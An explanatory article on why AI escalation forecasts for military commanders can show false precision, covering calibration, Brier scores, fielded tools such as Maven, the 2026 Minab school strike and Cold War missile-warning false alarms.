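# Uncertainty and false precision in AI escalation estimates for military command

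## What is an AI escalation estimate, and when is its precision false?

An AI escalation estimate is an AI system's forecast of whether a conflict will grow in intensity or scope. Military staffs want such forecasts because a commander in a crisis must often choose between plans before anyone can know how the other side will react. The forecast may be a sentence, a range or a single number. Numbers can mislead because software can display more digits than the evidence supports.

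In an invented example, a panel on a headquarters screen during a standoff at sea reads "Probability of adversary escalation within 72 hours: 73.4%". People have proposed similar products. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a sample of mostly American military software and lists proposed uses that include warning of preparations for war, forecasting political instability and estimating the probability that a chosen plan will succeed. To use the 73.4%, a commander would have to know what the adversary might escalate to, after which move by friendly forces, what data the figure is based on, and what to compare it with.

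### What the number refers to

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the U.S. Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds are therefore partly a matter of opinion, and "adversary escalation" could mean a call-up of reservists, a missile strike or a nuclear alert. The study distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step that only its opponent regards as escalatory, and from accidents such as bombing the wrong target. A tool that looks for signs of preparation has some chance of detecting a deliberate attack, but it has much less evidence to use in predicting an accident because nobody plans one.

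The choice of event also changes the base rate, which is how often the event happens in general, before anyone considers the evidence of the present case. *Back to the Brink*, a study from the Dutch think tank HCSS, reports more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45% of which involved no violence. The base rate is therefore a little over half if any violence counts as escalation, and lower if only full-scale war counts. Both figures cover the whole life of a crisis, so the base rate for a single 72-hour window would be lower still. The base rate can also change with the reference class, which is the set of past cases used to calculate it.

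An escalation estimate is most useful when it is tied to a course of action, one of the alternative plans that a military staff prepares for a commander to choose from. Suppose the 73.4% applies if the fleet sails closer. The panel doesn't show the figure for holding position, so the commander can't tell how much sailing closer adds to the danger. If that figure is 72%, sailing closer adds almost nothing, but if it is 20%, the choice of plan matters a great deal.

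Probasco and colleagues are sceptical about the data behind such estimates. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of past cases and physical laws to work with. An outcome such as a popular uprising has at most hundreds of recorded instances, and an adversary works to conceal and deceive. They suggest replacing "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed within some number of weeks in 90% of the cases where observers had seen indicators X, Y and Z. The second wording lets a reader ask whether today's crisis resembles those cases. It should also give the number of cases, because nine out of ten and nine hundred out of a thousand are both 90%. That number is part of the estimate's provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it.

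### From analyst to commander

The software behind the panel is an AI decision-support system, which uses AI to give a human decision-maker information, forecasts or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, found no single clean definition in the literature and instead listed six functions, from taking in data of all kinds to automating some of the steps that carry out a decision. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees; developers now train them on large bodies of data. Their uses include comparing courses of action and early warning, which means detecting and reporting signs of an attack or crisis in time to respond.

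An estimate passes from analysts to planners to the commander. An analyst queries the system and sees the output closest to its sources. Planners develop courses of action and set out the risks of each; RAND holds that air commanders and their staffs have a duty to advise their superiors on the escalation risks of prospective plans. The commander then chooses among them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a similar sequence for targeting. The system gives analysts a ranked list with confidence levels and sources, an analyst asks for strike options, and an officer, a military lawyer and the authorising commander weigh the result. By then, they argue, the software has already framed the decision. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

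A figure is easier to pass from analyst to commander than its caveats are. The analyst may know that an estimate of 73.4% is based on eleven past crises and a week of patchy satellite coverage, but the commander's briefing slide may have room only for the number.

### Four things in one figure

The panel is supposed to show how likely the event is. How a commander should treat that estimate also depends on how good the evidence is, how far the model can be trusted in this case, and how much experts disagree.

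*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) explains why a probability does not show how much evidence supports it. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning after studying the race closely and finding it even, or without having studied it at all. Intelligence agencies try to mark the difference with a separate rating of analytic confidence, meaning how sound the basis of a judgement is. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected Syrian reactor at al-Kibar. Hayden had no doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but he could not find the programme's other parts, so he gave the judgement with low confidence. Bush decided against a strike on the basis of that low confidence, which a display showing only "95%" would have omitted.

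Trust in the evidence does not justify trust in the model, because good evidence can go into a model that does not suit the case. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that identifies flooded buildings from overhead images: a version trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. A model trained on one adversary's border crises may likewise do badly on another's naval crises. Overall test results do not show whether a model suits a particular case. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the U.S. Army War College, argues that asking whether a system is reliable works reasonably well when AI classifies objects, but less well when it predicts enemy behaviour. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published *Reducing the Risks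 of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, describes technical failure in its summary of the report as a new source of uncertainty that could combine with human error in a crisis and lead to escalation.

Averaging experts' estimates hides their disagreement and the reasons for it. If half of a panel says 95% and the other half says 52%, the mean is 73.5%, about the same as if everyone had said 73%. The search for Osama bin Laden is the standard example. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in the compound at Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When President Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, while he had grown wary of circumstantial evidence after Iraq.

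Single numbers can still be appropriate. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser note that estimates in the bin Laden case ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and that Obama found the discussion confusing. They argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one clearer point estimate (a single number for an uncertain quantity). An uncertainty range (an interval showing which other values the evidence allows) can leave each listener to pick a favourite value. According to KUNC's radio interview *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Obama treated the odds as a 50-50 coin flip, which in effect gave most weight to the least credible estimates. In the interview, Friedman recommends giving a clear likelihood, roughly a weighted average of people's views, and stating separately how much confidence they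 had in it.

One objection to separating probability from the strength of the evidence is that only the probability matters in classical decision theory, so a 70% chance should lead to the same choice whether the evidence is weak or strong. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept the theoretical point but reply that using force on weak evidence raises ethical and political questions that a probability does not answer, and that a commander may be able to wait. They therefore also ask how much further study would be likely to change the estimate. The Syrian reactor was years from producing weapons material, so waiting carried little risk. At Abbottabad, by spring 2011, officials had no feasible ways left to learn more, and the occupants might leave. A commander with a 72-hour window likewise has to work out whether further study is likely to change the estimate in that time, and what waiting would risk.

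Officials seem able to use these distinctions when they get them, though the evidence comes from a survey experiment and not from a command post. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound. They independently varied the reliability of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of new information, and each affected how respondents judged the decision.

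### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome cannot show whether an estimate of 73.4% was right. If no escalation follows, the tool may have been wrong, or an outcome with a 26.6% chance may have occurred. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, illustrates the standard test with a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses it. The test is to collect all the battles that generals gave a 70% chance of winning and check whether they won about 70% of them. Estimates are calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

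The Brier score measures forecast accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. If the panel shows 73.4% and escalation follows, that forecast scores (1 − 0.734)², or 0.071. If escalation does not follow, it scores 0.734², or 0.539. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

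Now suppose three invented tools each assess the same 100 crises, of which 20 escalate.

| Tool | Stated probability of escalation | Crises that escalated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.160 |
| B | 80% for 20 crises, 5% for the other 80 | 16 of the 20, 4 of the 80 | 0.070 |
| C | 73.4% for all 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.445 |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help tell a dangerous crisis from a safe one because it always gives the base rate. It still scores 0.16, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so a vendor who advertised a score of 0.16 would have shown very little. Tool B is also calibrated, and it can separate dangerous crises from safe ones, an ability called discrimination. Tool C gives its estimate to a tenth of a percentage point but scores far worse than always answering 50%. Rounding its estimate to 70% would only lower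 the score to 0.41, because the extra decimal place is not its main fault.

### False precision and its neighbours

False precision means stating an estimate more exactly than its evidence and method justify. The chance of drawing an ace from a shuffled deck can be stated as 7.7% because four of the 52 cards are aces. Most escalation estimates have no comparable basis for a decimal place.

Even if crises were so alike that a tool could find its percentage just by counting how many escalated, it would need about 300 crises to estimate a share near 73% to within five points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. Getting within one point would take about 7,500 crises, and justifying the ".4", which means getting within 0.05 points, would take about three million. HCSS counts a little over 450 crises of every kind over a century. A model can produce a figure from fewer cases by assuming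 how those cases resemble one another, but then the digits depend on those assumptions.

False precision differs from error, overconfidence and vagueness. If the evidence in the standoff supports nothing finer than "somewhere between 55% and 85%", then a figure of 73.4% is falsely precise, even if the true chance is 73.4%. A figure of 30% would be an error, and rounding would not correct it. A figure of 98% would be overconfident, since it expresses more certainty than the evidence allows. "Escalation cannot be ruled out" would be vague, since it leaves out information that the staff has.

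Overconfidence is common among the people who would read the panel. Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time, so using a round number did not prevent overconfidence. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, yet 68% of those he scored did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, so they measure intuition rather than finished intelligence work.

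Leaving out numbers does not prevent false precision either. Friedman found much the same bias when officials answered with verbal probabilities, words or phrases such as "likely" (official scales tie many of these to ranges of numbers). A report can also state a guess as a fact, which is the most exact claim possible because it implies a likelihood of 100%. Friedman and Zeckhauser read the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion partly in this way. The case for a nuclear programme relied on circumstantial evidence, interpreted in the light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour, and the published reports did not make clear how much of the conclusion came from prior belief. Morell later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. A decision-support system that summarises the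 standoff as "the adversary will respond with a missile strike" would also be stating a guess as a fact.

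## Which tools do militaries use, and do they show uncertainty?

The 73.4% panel is invented. Real tools are harder to examine because most public knowledge of them comes from officials' remarks, company claims and press reports, which usually describe what the software does but rarely what it displays. Some tools give a score, some rank options and others write summaries. One company claims to have forecast an actual invasion with 80% certainty. Public accounts seldom mention a range or any indication of how strong the evidence is.

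Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that militaries do not disclose the details of their planning systems, so outsiders cannot easily judge how advanced those systems are. A tool may therefore display uncertainty even if no such display is publicly known.

### Forecasts of reactions and attacks

The closest known counterpart to the invented panel belongs to US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Pacific. Reuters reported in December 2021 that the command had built software to calculate "strategic friction" with China, using data from early 2020 onward. The software was meant to help officials judge, up to four months ahead, whether an arms sale or a congressional visit to Taiwan might provoke an outsized Chinese reaction.

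A friction score helps planners choose between courses of action by ranking them, but it isn't a probability. If a visit scores 60 and an arms sale scores 40 (both numbers are invented), a planner can't tell whether either is likely to bring a military response. Nor can anyone check the 60 against later events, as they could check a series of 60% forecasts.

The data also went back less than two years when Reuters described the tool. American and Chinese forces did not fight each other in that time, so the data could not show the software what comes before an armed clash between them. At best, they could show what comes before diplomatic protests, sanctions or extra military flights near Taiwan.

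Raven Sentry, an experimental system that American forces used in Afghanistan before the 2021 withdrawal, had the narrower job of warning of insurgent attacks. Thomas Spahr, an army officer who worked on it, has written that it reached about 70% accuracy by October 2020. How good that is depends on what "accuracy" means. If attacks occurred in 30 of 100 cases, each covering one district for one week, software that never gave a warning would be right in 70 of them but useless. If the 70% instead means that attacks followed 70% of the warnings, the tool would have done far better than the 30% base rate in this example. Insurgents attacked often enough for the team to compare warnings with outcomes, which is rarely possible for wars between states.

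The 80% claim concerns a much rarer event, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor working for part of the US government, used generative AI to predict the invasion four months in advance. The software drew on more than 5,000 streams of open data in 250 languages. The article doesn't describe a screen or report showing the prediction, so "80% certainty" could mean the probability of an invasion or the model's confidence in its own answer.

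If it was a probability, the forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.04. But a company that issues many warnings will have some successes to advertise, so a buyer would also need to see its forecasts of wars that didn't happen. Rhombus says it also alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations. Those events happen more often, so a record of those alerts would be a better test than the invasion forecast.

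Other intelligence tools give no forecast. Bajak describes CIA software that could alert an analyst outside working hours that something needed attention, without saying what, because the subject was classified. Thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies use another CIA tool, Osiris, which writes annotated summaries of open sources. The annotations help analysts trace where a statement came from, but they don't show how likely it is to be true. Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director for analysis, doubted that any president would accept a judgement that the agency could support only by saying a black box had produced it.

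### Planning software

In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge. The project aims to bring AI agents, simulation and war-gaming into planning at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. These aims come from announcements by the buyer and the vendor, and they don't establish what planners will see alongside each plan, including whether they will see any measure of uncertainty.

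Park and colleagues, who work at South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and a university, set out a fuller design. A language model interprets the operational plan. Other software combines images, video, text and sensor data to assess the terrain and the enemy, and identifies the courses of action the enemy is most able to take. War-gaming models suited to the size of the unit test the friendly options, and the commander's side picks the most effective one. Park and colleagues propose how to build such a system but report no trial with a staff.

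Uncertainty can easily disappear between those steps. Suppose the assessment gives the enemy three possible plans, at 45%, 35% and 20%. If the software carries only the leading plan forward, it will test every friendly option against a plan that the enemy has a 55% chance of not following, yet the final comparison may still look precise. Park and colleagues write that if the assessment of the battlefield is imprecise, predictions of enemy action become much less accurate and commanders may make the wrong decision. A planner would therefore need to see the enemy plans that the software dropped, and how each friendly option performs against them.

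AI tools appeal to militaries because they are fast. A Navy AI program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes (The Decoder, *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, 2026). Staffs could use the saved time to test more assumptions, but the figure doesn't show whether they do so.

### The Maven Smart System

The best publicly documented tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs for targeting and for command and control, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Users can plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest possible targets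 and help staff rank ways to hit them, down to the fuel and munitions. Maven uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

Maven's known outputs are a shared picture, suggestions, rankings and summaries. Public accounts describe it as a tool for operations and logistics, not for forecasting escalation. But staff judge what an adversary is about to do partly from that picture, so an error in Maven can cause an error in an escalation estimate.

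A ranked list doesn't show whether the first option is far ahead of the second or nearly equal to it. The targeting software that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe shows confidence levels with its list, but Albergotti's description of Maven mentions none. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, puts Maven's object identification accuracy at roughly 60%, but this overall figure doesn't give the confidence level for any single identification.

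During the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 AI tools inside Maven. One summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four to five hours of staff time, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which relays an interview by the trade outlet DefenseScoop. Another summarised diplomatic cables likely to affect access to bases and airspace. The specialists had to deliver a first working version within 24 hours, and about half of the tools are still in use.

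A day is long enough to see that a tool saves time, but too short to learn how often its summaries omit expressions of doubt in a cable or leave out an important cable. DefenseScoop reported no independent check even of the time savings. Data feeds from the same command now appear on the dashboard of the commander of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Shared links have replaced the slides and emails that used to carry this information, so staff officers may have fewer chances to add caveats by hand.

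According to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A staff with one system has less to reconcile, but it may also lose the warning it used to get when two systems gave different answers.

### Chinese projects

Public information about Chinese tools comes largely from procurement requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wants software to forecast social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters from news, social media and business data. Some requests specify a display that follows major events on a map as they develop. One is for a tool that would tabulate the time, place and circumstances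 of certain events and predict their "future direction". Another is for a tool that would help operational commanders plan a response to major events at home or abroad.

These requests are close to a specification for an escalation forecaster. The quoted passages include no request for a probability, a range or a record of past accuracy, but the researchers quote only parts of the documents, and their data exclude classified requests. A request also doesn't prove that anyone built the tool. Most of the contracts were small and ran for three to six months, which suggests they were experiments.

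According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees such tools as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This is worrying if a tool gives a forecast without stating its uncertainty, because the officers who most need help with a judgement may be the least able to challenge the forecast. The researchers also think that growing reliance on AI to interpret world events could complicate escalation control. If the United States held a ship back to signal restraint, both the software and a Chinese general would have to interpret the signal correctly.

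Chinese researchers have also described scenario generators. Reuters reported in 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University claimed its system, built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This figure measures only speed. Running more scenarios makes a simulation's percentage estimates more stable, but it adds no evidence about how a real adversary behaves.

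### The 2026 drive for speed

American forces adopted these tools much faster in 2026. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, from January, holds that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully behave as their users intend. The Navy later took the same position. According to The Decoder, the Navy's version calls for warships to carry language models and AI agents that work even when an enemy cuts communications. A ship that had lost communications could not ask headquarters for a second opinion on an estimate.

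GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, went from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. People use it for office work, planning and combat operations, but the total doesn't show how many use it for each. A senior official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line by the end of the fiscal year.

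The most capable commercial models moved onto military networks too. The Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to build what it calls an "AI-first fighting force", according to Hindustan Times' *AI vs humans in battlefield* (2026). OpenAI agreed to run its models on classified networks. Anthropic lost its $200 million defence contract after a dispute over limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Central Command nevertheless used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the Iran war, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

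Officials defend the pace by pointing to results. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He and others argue that AI lets leaders make better decisions faster. In WTOP News' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), an Associated Press report, special forces officials argue more modestly that software should take over dull tasks so that people have more time for judgement. This is the better argument for using AI on escalation estimates. A commander with 72 hours benefits if the staff reads its cables in one hour and spends the next ten questioning what they mean.

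The Navy strategy's key metric, however, is Mean Time to Effect, which runs from the capture of new data to a concrete military response. Under that metric, time spent checking whether an estimate is reliable counts as delay. The count of 13,000 targets also measures only how much the force did, and a force can strike quickly using an incorrect record.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that troops must be very careful about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, and that people need confidence that it will direct violence only where they intend. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, warned of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs". Critics at a Washington hearing in September said that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans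 can authenticate, critics warn*).

Helen Toner, who leads the research centre CSET, thinks the public underestimates how carefully the American military treats new technology, since commanders want to avoid friendly fire and misidentified targets. That may be true of commanders in general, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of the first uses of military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology reduced harm to civilians.

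### The Minab strike and the age of data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American strikes on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Much of what follows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

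The case concerns a target record rather than an escalation forecast, but it shows how a display can present outdated information as current. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and American intelligence had listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a tool that wasn't linked to the main target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

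That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026). Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times but never updated its record, and the New York Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old.

Imagery seven years old in early 2026 would date from about 2019, after the walls and the soccer pitch had appeared. If the reports are right, the pictures were therefore recent enough to show the school, and the problem was the outdated label "Revolutionary Guard facility". Printing the image's date beside the target would then have helped only a little. Even a "last reviewed" date might have reassured people, because reviewers had looked at the site and not changed the label. A commander would have needed to know when someone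 last confirmed that the building was still military, and on what evidence.

Reporters have given two accounts of the cause. Albergotti, writing in March, blamed the people who maintain the target lists. His sources said the compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. By his account, people missed the changes in the imagery and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to record it. Better software might then have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have turned up the school.

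In an investigation published in September, Bloomberg accepts that the records were wrong but places more emphasis on the process that used them. Planners hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to several minutes. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

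Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, which might have caught the error. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site, though officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts. The Decoder notes that another optional check, on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, may not have taken place either.

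The September account deserves more weight on how staff used Maven, because it comes from people who worked on the inquiry. It does not show that an AI system chose to attack a school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes the same point. The two accounts can both be true. A person left a wrong label in a database, and other people took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the label was correct.

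Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying further Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Staff also use more open-source information and must refresh planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the new checks have caught some anomalies.

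Such a flag is one of the few publicly documented ways a fielded American system marks its inputs as doubtful. It could also strengthen the habit that caused trouble at Minab, where some staff wrongly believed before the strike that Maven would warn them about bad data. Now that it sometimes does, staff may put too much trust in the data for a target without a flag. They would need to know how many bad records the checks miss to judge what the absence of a flag means, and no such figure is public. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a wrong label will stay there until a person changes it.

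Outdated data can distort an escalation estimate. If a database still places an adversary's missile brigade in barracks it left two years ago, software may treat the empty barracks as a sign of mobilisation and raise its estimate. Showing when someone last confirmed the brigade's location might reveal the mistake, but giving the estimate to more decimal places would not.

### What the rules require

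The main published rules on military AI call for systems that people can understand, trace and test. None specifically requires a decision-support tool to show a range, a confidence rating or the age of its data.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have interfaces that operators can understand and that give clear feedback on the system's status. Its main purpose is to govern weapons, not software that advises a commander about an adversary's likely reaction. Even for such software, status feedback can show that the system is working normally when its forecast is poorly founded.

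The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It is not legally binding. Endorsing states should ensure that defence personnel can audit how a system was built, and should train users to understand its limits and resist automation bias. Such training would help someone reading the 73.4%, but the declaration leaves the design of the screen to each state. The principles for responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy likewise call for applications to be explainable, traceable and reliable. A developer could interpret "explainable" as requiring a forecast to show its uncertainty, or could claim to meet the principle by listing the model's data sources and showing a single number.

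American intelligence analysts work under a more exact rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires them to explain the uncertainty behind their major judgements and to state likelihood separately from confidence. The directive applies to the analytic products of intelligence agencies, so a planning staff that gets an escalation estimate from its own software may receive a number whose uncertainty no analyst has had to explain.

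The policies of 2026 push mainly towards faster use. The Navy strategy's six goals cover deployment, data, infrastructure, approvals, staff skills and cooperation with partners, but none deals with how a tool should show uncertainty. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70% understaffed and nearly half of its responsible-AI plan unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). If the Pentagon adopted a rule on displaying uncertainty, it would still need people to check each new tool against it, including the tools that staff build in a day.

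## What do false alarms in early warning show about stated certainty?

Missile warning has the longest public record of automated systems reporting attacks that were not happening. Duty officers had minutes to form a judgement about an adversary from a machine's output, as a commander reading the 73.4% panel would. Their screens showed a word or a count of missiles rather than a percentage, and a bare count such as "200" gives no indication of uncertainty.

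### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed a mass Soviet raid that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The main primary source is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown wrote that NORAD's operations staff could not immediately tell that the raid was false. It looked real because it was a test scenario written to resemble an attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the pattern as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

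The officers could also check the sensors. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites showed no launches and the radars no submarine missiles. The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly. Officials at both noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds, and NORAD's staff began to see it after about a minute. An emergency conference of the command centres judged in less than six minutes that the threat was not real.

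Accounts differ on how American forces responded to the alarm. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown's account is the better evidence. He had a motive to reassure the president, but he was writing in secret within weeks of the event, and he admitted that fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off by mistake.

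NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers. Their account is consistent with Brown's memo only if "almost from the outset" means after the first minute. The officers also gave it when they already knew the warning was false.

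According to the Archive, software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers when the scenario somehow crossed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers instead blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

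Test data caused other alarms. In March 1980, a simulated target registered as real during tests at a radar site not yet in service, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the commander of a Soviet radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official in January 1978 without notifying his superiors. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. To catch any of these errors, officers needed to know where the data came from, and a mark reading "test" would have been enough. A closer look at the simulated missiles would not have helped.

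### NORAD's assessment and the sensors' reports

American missile warning treats sensor data and NORAD's analysis of it as separate messages. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the arrangement from declassified papers and a Senate report. NORAD received data from every satellite and radar and sent its analysis to three other command centres, which also received data directly from the sensors that watch for submarine-launched missiles. An officer at one of those centres therefore had one set of displays for the direct data and another for NORAD's analysis.

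Signs of a threat led to a conference call at one of three levels. The lowest was routine. The centres held more than 3,000 such calls in 1979 and 1980, and fewer than 100 a year concerned a possible threat to North America. The second level brought in senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third brought in the president, and as of 1980 nobody had ever convened it. During these calls, NORAD gave a formal assessment of whether the threat was real. This was the system in 1980, and current procedures may differ.

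The alarms of June 1980 show how the separation worked under strain. A faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 into routine NORAD messages that should have read "000" missiles. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27, bomber crews received orders to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave an "all clear" at 2:28 because no sensor had detected anything, and it assessed the information as false at 2:40. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the conference to the second level at 2:49. NORAD issued its formal "NO" at 2:54, and the conference ended at 2:57.

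The officers had a clear human judgement that nothing was happening, but the numbers on the screen kept the alert going for about half an hour. The Senate report explained the raised conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this explanation far too generous and raises the question of why nobody stopped the process earlier. It suggests that the checklists lacked an option for an officer who didn't trust the display.

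Agreement between several screens added little evidence of an attack, because the bad numbers all came from NORAD's computer. When the fault returned on 6 June, one centre's screen showed 2,000 missiles, another's 2,020 and a third's six. This disagreement was a better clue that the alarm was false than any of the counts. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although the previous false alarm had been only three days earlier.

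More senior officials had fewer clues. According to Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, Brzezinski was told by telephone at three in the morning that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. A minute before he meant to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. Whichever is right, Brzezinski had only the reported number of missiles to go on until the third call.

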